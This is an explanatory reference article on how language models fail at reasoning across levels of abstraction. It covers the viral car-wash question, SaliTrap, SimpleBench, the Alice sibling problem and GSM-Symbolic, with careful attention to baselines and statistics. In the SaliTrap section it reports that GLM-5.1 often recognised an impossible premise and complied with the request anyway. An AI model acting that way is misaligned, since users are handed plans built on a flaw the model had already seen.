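# Generative AI and reasoning across levels of abstraction: the errors people easily notice and what they show

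## What it means to reason across levels of abstraction

Reasoning across levels of abstraction means moving between the particulars of a case, the rule that covers them and the purpose of the rule, while keeping all three consistent. A driver reasons this way when she crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance pass, because she sees the road, knows the rule about the line and knows what the rule is for. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing data, often does this too, but it sometimes fails in ways that look absurd to anyone reading the answer. Researchers have collected such failures, built tests around them and argued over what they show about the limits of these systems.

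### Language models and reasoning models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections when it makes mistakes. A second phase of training usually follows, in which developers show the model worked examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Nobody writes in a rule such as "oven temperatures do not scale with the number of guests" by hand, so if the model has anything that functions as such a rule, it came from the examples.

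A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These written steps are the reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model on a riddle, using responses adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and sits dry until it drowns. The ordinary model answered "a sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Just before answering, however, it wrote that the pencil and the candle seem to fit well because being up high or drowned is not key to how people make or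 use them. That is a reason to reject them, so the model reached the right answer through a step that makes no sense.

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A model's reasoning trace looks like a series of such steps, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and we can't tell whether it does from how tidy or muddled it is.

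### Abstraction and generalisation

An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing or situation and drops the rest, so it fits many cases. The level of abstraction is how much detail the description keeps. Three levels are enough to describe most of the evidence on language models: the details, the rule and the purpose.

*AbstRaL* (2025), a paper on training LLMs to reason through abstractions, gives a more precise definition for school-style problems. An abstraction removes a problem's context but leaves its solution unchanged. For example, "twice 800 grams of potatoes for a party" becomes "2 × 800". Writing "1,600" doesn't count as an abstraction because it is already the solution.

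The purpose of a description determines which details it can leave out. A map can omit footpaths if it is for drivers, but not if it is for walkers. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), the model receives a detailed planning problem in a formal language, a short description of the setting and a statement of the abstraction's purpose, and has to produce a simpler version of the problem that meets that purpose. The paper describes fitting an abstraction to a given purpose as a significant challenge. It is harder than only dropping detail, which any summary does.

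Neural networks also form a kind of internal abstraction. In a network that processes images, early layers may pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. Nobody chooses these features, and they may differ from the ones a person would use.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those seen in training. The difference may be slight (new numbers in a familiar problem) or large (a rule the model has never seen applied), and claims about generalisation are hard to compare unless they specify how large it is. Outsiders also rarely know what the training data contained. Researchers often get around this with controlled variation, changing one feature of a problem, such as its names or numbers, while keeping its logical structure the same. A model that relies on the structure should still answer correctly.

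### A recipe, doubled

The following invented example illustrates the terms. A recipe for potato gratin serves four and calls for 800 grams of potatoes, 400 millilitres of cream and an hour in the oven at 180 °C. Someone asks a model for a version that serves eight, and the model replies with 1.6 kilograms of potatoes, 800 millilitres of cream and an oven temperature of 360 °C.

In a doubled gratin recipe, the quantities and the temperature are the details, the rule is to double, and the purpose is to make the same dish for more people. The purpose determines what should be doubled. Eight people eat twice as many potatoes as four, so the potatoes double. The temperature stays the same, even with two gratins side by side in one oven, because the heat acts on every spoonful alike and each should come out as it did before.

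The arithmetic also shows that doubling the oven temperature is a mistake, because the result depends on the unit. Doubling 800 grams of potatoes gives the same amount whether the cook weighs them in grams or ounces. Doubling 180 °C gives 360 °C, but if the same temperature is written as 356 °F, doubling it gives 712 °F, which is about 378 °C.

A cook would easily notice the mistake in a recipe that called for baking at 360 °C, because an ordinary kitchen oven doesn't get that hot and the cook can picture what would come out of one that did. Either reason would be enough. A subtler mistake, such as a wrong baking time, might go unnoticed. If all the potatoes go into one deeper dish, the baking time should change somewhat, but experienced cooks could disagree about how much.

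The recipe can go wrong in at least four ways. This sorting is the reference's own and does not come from the research literature.

- Inferring the wrong rule from cases. Suppose a model has only seen pairs of ingredient lists, one for four people and one for eight. "Double every ingredient" fits them all, and so does "double every number". A model that settles on "double every number" has found an unintended rule: it fits the examples but is not the one their author had in mind. Nothing exposes it until a recipe with an oven temperature turns up.
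- Misapplying a known rule. The model says, correctly, that only the ingredients double, and then writes 600 millilitres of cream.
- Choosing the wrong level. "Scale the recipe to the number of guests" is true, and no help to someone standing in a shop. The opposite mistake is to treat the recipe for eight as a different dish because its quantities do not match.
- Losing the purpose while handling details. The model gets every quantity right, learns that the gratin overflows the baking dish, and trims the ingredients until they fit. The gratin now feeds five.

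A wrong answer seldom shows what caused it. When doubling a recipe, a model might write an oven temperature of 360 °C because it had learned to double every number, because it had learned the right rule but failed to apply it, or because it had lost track of the goal of making dinner. To tell these causes apart, researchers can, for instance, ask the model to state the rule in words, or change the numbers and ask again.

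### Errors people avoid and errors people notice

Someone who says that "any person would see" a mistake may mean that people rarely make it themselves or that they readily notice it in someone else's answer. These claims need different evidence. To show that people rarely make the mistake, researchers have to give people the same task and count the errors. To show that people notice it, researchers have to present finished answers, some right and some wrong, and record which ones people question without a hint. A reader who questions every answer would catch every error, so researchers also have to record how often people question the right ones.

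The errors people rarely make are often not the ones they easily notice. Writers frequently leave out words, yet they quickly spot a missing word in a colleague's draft. Hardly anyone accidentally invents a journal article with a plausible title and a list of authors, but LLMs do cite works that do not exist, and a reader who never looks the article up will see no sign of the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of over-reliance for a related reason: users trust wrong answers written in fluent, confident prose.

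In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) similarly separate errors that humans typically avoid from errors in which models reproduce human biases. The first group includes sticking to a learned pattern after the context has changed, and letting earlier information crowd out a later update, a problem that affects models far more than people. The second includes anchoring, where an early piece of information pulls the answer towards it, and framing, where two wordings of the same question get different answers. These comparisons concern how people answer questions, and leave open how many people would notice the same errors in an answer they were shown.

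Published examples of chatbot errors are poor evidence of how easily people notice them. People who see a screenshot of a chatbot's blunder already know that something is wrong, whereas a user who asked for a recipe has no such warning.

### What can create or hide a failure

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Most developers do not currently track or disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It mostly hides failures, since a model whose training data included the gratin recipe for eight can reproduce "180 °C" without working anything out. But contamination can also create apparent failures. If scores drop when researchers replace an old test with new questions, this can look like a collapse in ability, though the old score may have been too high. A model trained on many copies of a famous puzzle may also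 give the famous answer to an altered version. This is a real error, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the altered puzzle if it had never been trained on the original.

The harness, which developers often call scaffolding, is the software around a model during a test that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. A calculator in the harness hides weak arithmetic. A tight limit on answer length makes the model fail if it runs out of room before finishing. The wording of the request also matters. Models became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and the prompt. So a failed test is evidence about a model in a particular harness, and how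 far the result applies to the model in general depends on how many other set-ups the researchers tried.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, under stated conditions. A model that scores 80% has done better than people who score 75%, but without a baseline, readers tend to imagine a person who gets everything right, and the model seems to have failed at something easy. Careless or hurried participants can lower the baseline enough to hide a real gap between people and the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, sets out what a report should state: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions of the test, and any important difference between the people's test and the model's. If there is no baseline, the report should explain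 why. These requirements are not specific to chemistry or biology. For errors that are supposed to be obvious, recruitment matters most, since cooks and people who have never used an oven would set very different baselines for the gratin.

### The dispute since 2023

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 paper by the UK Government Office for Science that drew on more than 50 experts, describes a disagreement over whether AI models can reason. Developers cited their models' good results in bar examinations and graduate admissions tests as evidence that they could, but the same models often failed at relatively simple problems. Some experts thought the successes came from abstract reasoning that would carry over to new tasks, while others thought the models were inferring patterns from their training data in a more limited way. Some evidence supported the second view, since models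 did better where their training data held more relevant material and planned worse when researchers gave the key variables in a problem random names.

The office also observed that the distinction between true reasoning and pattern matching may matter less if the resulting skill carries over well to less closely related tasks. This observation is useful because researchers can test whether a skill carries over, but they have no agreed test for "true" reasoning.

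The 2023 account of what models can do is out of date. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, called capabilities "jagged" because the same systems excelled at difficult tests and failed at some basic tasks. It also said most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. Pavlus recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. One solved problem doesn't show that models can do this reliably, but it does show that "could not" was too strong. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 62.7% between spring and September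 2026 on the standard harness of the test's maker, ARC Prize. Because abilities change this quickly and differ between models, a claim that models fail at something should include the date and the model tested.

Opinion on how to interpret the successes has shifted less. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which began as a summer-school poster, disputes the view that LLMs only string words together by their statistics. It uses tasks modelled on invented languages to argue that patterns of which symbols occur together cannot explain how well models follow rules, and that models must be using some more abstract pattern. Even if this is right, a model can still pick the wrong abstract pattern, like a cook who doubles every number on the recipe card. The argument therefore bears on whether LLMs abstract at all, and much less on whether they do so reliably.

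Song and colleagues leave the dispute aside and sort the failures. They count as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. That is a wide net, and it catches plain ignorance along with bad reasoning. Within it they distinguish failures by how far they spread and how stable they are:

- Fundamental failures turn up across many kinds of task, and the survey traces them to the design or training of LLMs. One example is the reversal curse: a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".
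- Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain, such as working out what another person believes.
- Robustness failures appear when a small change that leaves the meaning alone, such as a new order of multiple-choice options, changes the model's answer.

The doubled oven temperature could fit any of these categories. It is a robustness failure if the model doubles temperatures only when the request is worded a certain way. It is an application-specific limitation if the model makes errors in recipes but handles chemistry and engineering well. It may be a fundamental failure if the model doubles every number in any problem about scaling. The categories also overlap in the survey, which classifies cognitive biases as fundamental failures that appear as robustness problems. Calling a failure "fundamental" also makes a claim about its cause, and a pattern of wrong answers cannot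 establish that claim without evidence about how the models work.

Research on these failures typically starts with a simple test that exposes a glaring error, and larger studies then check how general the error is. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Song and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that some types of failure may be over-represented, and that multi-turn conversations, which are closer to real use, have been studied too little. They also call for researchers to keep permanent collections of failure cases, add new ones, and test the latest models on both old and new cases to see which failures persist.

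## Tests built from questions most people answer correctly

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted four chat assistants' replies to a one-line question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The question spread across social media because the right answer takes only one step of reasoning. The car has to be at the car wash, so someone must drive it there.

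The short distance triggers the mistake. Walking if it's close is a good rule for buying bread or posting a letter, because only the person needs to get there. To wash a car, the car has to get there too. The asker doesn't mention this, as hardly anyone would, and a model that answers from the distance alone tells them to walk. That leaves the car at home and defeats the purpose of the trip, which the asker stated at the outset.

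### One run, then ten

Four days after the original post, Felix Wunderlich reported a larger trial in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich wrote for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, so the report is also marketing, but it describes the method and links to the full data. Each model received only the question, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a user's message). It had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning.

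On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. The other 42 chose to walk and gave much the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment.

Two of the 11 correct answers gave bad reasons for driving. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro argued that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Neither argument relied on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, Sonar wrote the same essay each time but concluded that the user should walk.

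Some of the other models that had succeeded also gave wrong answers when the test was repeated. Only five models chose to drive in all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Two models chose to drive in eight runs, GPT-5 did in seven, 12 did in one to six, and 33 never did.

Ten runs are much better evidence than a screenshot, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time will get a perfect score in about one in nine ten-run tests, and one that answers correctly 10% of the time will score zero in about a third of them. Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer was not "accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero, but ten identical requests are not enough to establish that. One of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, soon gave the correct answer in most trials when another researcher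 changed the prompt.

### The people who would walk

Wunderlich says the most common objection to the test was that people would fail it too. To check, Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people the same forced-choice question. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive and the rest chose to walk. Seven of the 53 models did better than the human average, and GPT-5 roughly matched it.

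With 10,000 answers, chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way. But a large sample doesn't correct for careless reading, and Wunderlich describes people choosing between two buttons with no time to think. The comparison is also uneven because the models had to write down a reason and the people apparently did not. People given more time might have scored much higher. The survey measured how often people avoid the mistake, not how often they would notice it in a chatbot's reply.

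Some commentators blamed the question instead. In IBM Think's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says such challenges test whether a model can work out what a user intends, and doubts how much a deliberately tricky question reveals. The wording does allow odd readings, such as a trip to check the queue. But if ambiguity had caused the errors, the models' explanations should have mentioned those readings, whereas the typical wrong answer was about saving fuel.

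Her colleague Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4.1 scored eight out of ten with reasoning and zero without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored two, Sonar Reasoning Pro scored zero, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, got every run right.

### Prompts that help, and prompts that undo the help

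Claude Sonnet 4.5 could find the answer with a different prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested it on a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away, running 20 trials for each of six prompts. The model scored 0% on the bare question. It scored 85% when the prompt made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, but only 30% when it was told about the user's car, including where it was parked. Jo's explanation is that having to state the task before reaching a conclusion makes the model state the implicit requirement.

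The same four-part instruction worked far less well inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the instruction produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials when used alone. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it produced the right answer in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials. Only two of those six correct responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five responses mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

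A model can therefore state the relevant fact without using it. The follow-up also weakens any general claim that a given model "passes" the car wash test, because changing the surrounding text can lower the score from perfect to zero.

### Taking away the reason to drive

"Drive" is the right answer, but a model that always recommends driving would also give it. Li and colleagues therefore also asked a matching question without the hidden requirement. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, so a model that takes the purpose of the trip into account should switch from "drive" to "walk".

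They began with seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Such files let researchers read off the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, without sampling answers. The team computed a score at each distance *d*:

*s(d)* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The score should fall with distance for the coffee shop, but it should be negative at every distance for the car wash, because the car has to go too.

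In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. The purpose of the trip therefore shifted the models towards driving but did not determine their choice. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings the team tried.

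The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every wording. It also had only a weak preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough for it to get the car wash question right. In Wunderlich's trial, the same model chose to drive in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues measured which one-word answer the model preferred, whereas Wunderlich asked for an explanation. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model.

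The team then wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 paired scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for the more demanding option. Five people judged each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the preferred action and the edit reversed it. The team finalized the questions before showing them to any model. The main measure, selectivity, is how often a model chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies, minus how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always chooses that option scores 1 − 1 = 0.

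The human raters scored 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, and the nine other models scored lower, down to 0.410 for Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human score is inflated, because they used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials without the requirement, it answered as if the requirement were there. It came fourth overall and would have come first if only questions like the car-wash one had counted.

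Questions in which an object has to be at the destination remained the hardest. Across the ten models, 73% of choices were correct on these questions, compared with at least 92% on every other type. GPT-5.4 got 47% right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average. The versions tested were available in July 2026, months after the original question went viral. Danilevsky had said that the viral examples no longer worked because models had learned them. That may be true of the exact question, but the tyre result suggests that what the models learned had not carried over to closely related questions.

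Prompting also looked less useful under this scoring. Li and colleagues tested four models with three general prompts, one of which asked the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.041. Jo had tested all six prompts on a question whose answer was "drive", so some of the gain could have come from the prompts making models more likely to answer "drive" in general.

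### Questions kept because models failed them

The car wash question became famous because models failed it. People rarely share the everyday questions that chatbots answer correctly, so a collection of viral failures can't show how common such failures are. Some researchers also choose test questions because models fail them.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that each hide an impossible premise among numbers that invite calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. A strong model tried each draft question. If it failed and the wording was natural enough, the question could be included. If it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. The paper states that SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses and that its scores don't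 estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

When a test keeps only the questions a model got wrong, scores on it reflect that filter as well as the model being tested. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and its errors are random. Its recorded score on the 100 questions it missed is 0%, but it would score about 90% on a second attempt. If the errors instead come from a stable weakness, it will fail most of the 100 again, and other models' scores will depend on how far they share that weakness.

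Four models took both CORE-100, where people's judgements decided which questions stayed in, and SaliTrap, where a model's failures did.

| | CORE-100: right when the requirement applies | CORE-100: wrongly acts on an absent requirement | SaliTrap: avoids the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 23.8% |
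| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 41.2% |
| People | 96% | 10% | no data |

Selection can't explain the whole gap, because the tests also differ in format. CORE-100 makes the choice visible by offering two labelled options, whereas a SaliTrap response has to point out the impossibility unprompted and refuse to produce a plan. Still, the two columns give very different impressions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best SaliTrap score of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Wu and colleagues collected no answers from people, so the test can't show how many people would fall for the same carefully concealed traps.

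SaliTrap is more informative about how models fail. On 44.0% of the questions, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. The paper also reports that this model complies 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes questions where it recognised the trap and refused. Including them lowers it to about 56%. Wu and colleagues then took cases of this kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the responses were correct. As in the car wash follow-up, the models had the knowledge but failed to use it during the original task.

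### SimpleBench

A test with many questions gives a steadier measure than one viral example, and SimpleBench is the best-known test built from questions that ordinary people find easy. It covers space and time, social situations, and what its makers call "linguistic adversarial robustness", or trick questions. Epoch AI's guide to the test, *SimpleBench*, reports 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so blind guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and the reported score is the average. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and to pick "the most realistic answer".

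An invented question illustrates the style. A waiter sets off with eight full glasses on a tray. He serves three, collects two empty ones, turns the tray over to read the label on the bottom, and walks back to the bar. How many glasses are on the tray when he gets there: 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10? Simple arithmetic gives 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, but anyone who pictures the waiter turning the tray over realizes that the glasses fall off and chooses 0.

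Trick wording can also make an answer marked wrong defensible. In this example, a charitable reader could answer 7 by supposing that the waiter put the glasses down before turning the tray over and then picked them up again. A low score could therefore mean that a model misjudges physical situations or that it reads questions more charitably than their author intended. The instruction to choose the most realistic answer helps, but it also suggests that the obvious calculation may be wrong, a warning that people don't give when they ask a chatbot an ordinary question.

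According to Epoch AI, the makers of the questions also intended them to be easy for people but still challenging for the models of the time. This selection made people likely to outscore the models from the start, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two compare on everyday questions in general.

### Passing a baseline set by nine people

Early on, Philip of the channel AI Explained, who created SimpleBench, claimed on a page titled *Simple Bench* that English speakers could score above 90% while leading models scored below 50%. The measured human score was lower, at 83.7%, but still about twice the 41.7% that SimpleBench reported for o1-preview.

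Models then caught up with people on SimpleBench. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks leaderboards in a newsletter, recorded in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. SimpleBench's makers have since struck out their statement that people outperform every tested model, including Claude Fable. Claude Fable 5's score is below the human baseline, so a later model must have prompted the change.

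Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) describes the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 86.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. Both scored above the human baseline of 83.7%, and the standard GPT-6 Astra scored just below it at 83.6%. The two leaders are the likely candidates for the first model to pass the baseline, but these figures don't show which did so first. Tabbit, which sells a web browser, cautions that it could not recheck the original leaderboard, so the figures are less reliable than a live table would be.

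Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over people is uncertain because the human average comes from only nine volunteers. All were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, or roughly one per question. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the human average could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 88%. The model's lead is smaller than that margin. The true uncertainty is larger still, because nine volunteers can differ a good deal from one another and from everyone else. The scores no longer support the claim that people beat every model on this test, but they are too close to show that the model is better than people in general.

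Training data may also explain part of the rise in scores. Philip originally described the questions as fully private, to keep them out of training data, but the project now also publishes a public set. Developers could train on that set or on the many online discussions of similar trick questions, and a model might then learn to reject the arithmetic answer whenever a question mentions a frying pan or a falling object. This habit would raise the SimpleBench score even if the model were no better at working out what happens in the scene. Li and colleagues' method would help test for this by pairing the question about the upturned tray with one in which the waiter keeps the tray level, and checking whether the model then answers 7.

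## Experiments that change a problem's details and keep its structure

Changing the errand at the car wash from washing the car to buying a gift card changes the right answer. Many researchers instead use controlled variation, changing only details that don't affect how to solve the problem.

In this design, each problem serves as its own control. A model that fails a single hard question may just lack a fact, but a model that solves one version of a problem has shown it knows enough to solve the others, provided they are equally hard. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence can change what a question means. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether researchers changed more than they intended.

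### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a short problem: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

If Alice has *M* sisters, her brother has *M* + 1, because he has all of Alice's sisters and Alice as well. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters.

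The team used four versions of the problem and ran each at least 30 times for every model and type of prompt. In 60 runs per version, the June 2023 GPT-4 almost never answered correctly when Alice had one brother and four sisters, but almost always did when she had four brothers and one sister. The result held whether the prompt asked for only a number or told the model to think carefully and check its work. With 60 runs, chance could shift a success rate by about 13 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a swing from near 0% to near 100%.

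The sampling method may exaggerate the swing, though. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.1. At that setting, a model that favours one of two possible next words 60 to 40 picks it about 98% of the time. A modest shift in preference between "4" and "5" could therefore produce a much larger change in the answers. The team reports that other settings produced the same main pattern, so the sensitivity is real, but its size is harder to interpret.

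The versions also differ in more than their numbers. The versions GPT-4 did best and worst on both use the numbers four and one, but swap the numbers of brothers and sisters. Some versions mention the sisters first and others the brothers. These differences shouldn't affect a solver that knows the rule, so the test is still fair, but it can't show which detail caused the model's errors.

To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, the team kept Alice's family and asked three easier questions:

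- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (*N*)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (*N* + *M*)
- How many girls are there in total? (*M* + 1)

Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original problem. The models could count Alice as a girl, but often left her out when counting her brother's sisters.

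On the version with four sisters, the most common wrong answer was 4, the number of sisters in the question. Asking the model many times and taking the most common answer therefore wouldn't help.

### Versions the models had not seen

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the team published the problem. It solved all four versions almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar problem that the team had not yet published. In one version of that problem, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. The task is to find how many brothers Alice has, which is seven because Bob is her brother too.

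The team suspected contamination and tested whether it could produce this pattern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of the original problem. Its success rate rose from near zero to a high level on the original and on the version that replaces Alice with Bob, but it still did badly on the version with both characters. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment can't show that it does.

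*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, added reasoning models. The team tested models on three less familiar problems to reduce the risk of contamination. One replaces Alice's siblings with male and female friends who all know each other. The other two are harder and involve cousins or overlapping groups of colleagues. Averaged over the three problems, the largest ordinary models stayed well below 20%. Most of the larger reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70%.

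Irrelevant changes still affected the accuracy of reasoning models. In the colleagues problem, Matilda belongs to both Alice's circle and Bob's, and the question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. Only the number of Alice's female colleagues varies. o3-mini answered correctly in over 90% of runs when Alice had one female colleague, and in under 10% when she had six.

These two versions may not be equally hard. A hasty reader could count Matilda in addition to Alice's female colleagues, even though she is already one of them. If Alice has only one female colleague, that woman has to be Matilda, so the mistake is easier to avoid. Giving the same versions to people would help test this conjecture.

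Models that scored well on harder tests could still fail the friends problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition but 59% of the friends problems. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, solved 73% of the competition problems but almost none of the friends problems.

The paper appeared in January 2026, but the newest leading models it tests, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025. It uses only a handful of templates, with four to six versions each, and acknowledges this lack of variety. It calls the original problem easy for adults and arguably even for children, but this is the team's judgement rather than a human baseline.

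The title of the 2024 preprint referred to a "complete reasoning breakdown", while the 2026 title refers to "generalization deficits". The newer wording fits the results better, because the stronger models usually reasoned correctly when they got the right answer but couldn't do so reliably across versions of the problem.

### Rewritten school mathematics

A single family puzzle may have its own quirks. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Apple, applied the same idea to 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, and restricted the numbers so that the answers made sense, for instance by avoiding fractions of a person. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions.

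They also wrote harder versions by adding conditions. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. If bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18.

In a third set, called GSM-NoOp, the team added a statement that was meant to sound relevant without affecting the answer.

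| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemma's by about eight points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

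The added conditions give the solver more to do, so they don't test whether changing a problem's details affects the score. A lower score could mean that longer problems are harder, for models as for people. o1-preview scored about as well on the longer problems as on the shorter ones.

### How much of the drop is real?

A model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 94%. Mirzadeh and colleagues originally treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that the test should allow for uncertainty in both sets of scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

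Chance alone could explain the variation in scores between sets of questions, which GSM-Symbolic also treats as a sign of fragility. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best of the 50 sets than on its worst. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would differ by about 18 points by chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong model of a reasoner. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses, and someone who doesn't should keep getting it wrong. But they found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had originally answered correctly. Comparing answers to versions of the same question is a better test of indifference to names than the average score. However, it requires perfect consistency, and the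 team only assumes that people come close to that.

Some rows in the results table also look like copying errors. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 61% on the original questions and the instruction-tuned version scored 74%, but the table lists the same score and spread for both on the rewritten questions. Two different models are very unlikely to match exactly by chance, so the changes reported for such pairs are unreliable.

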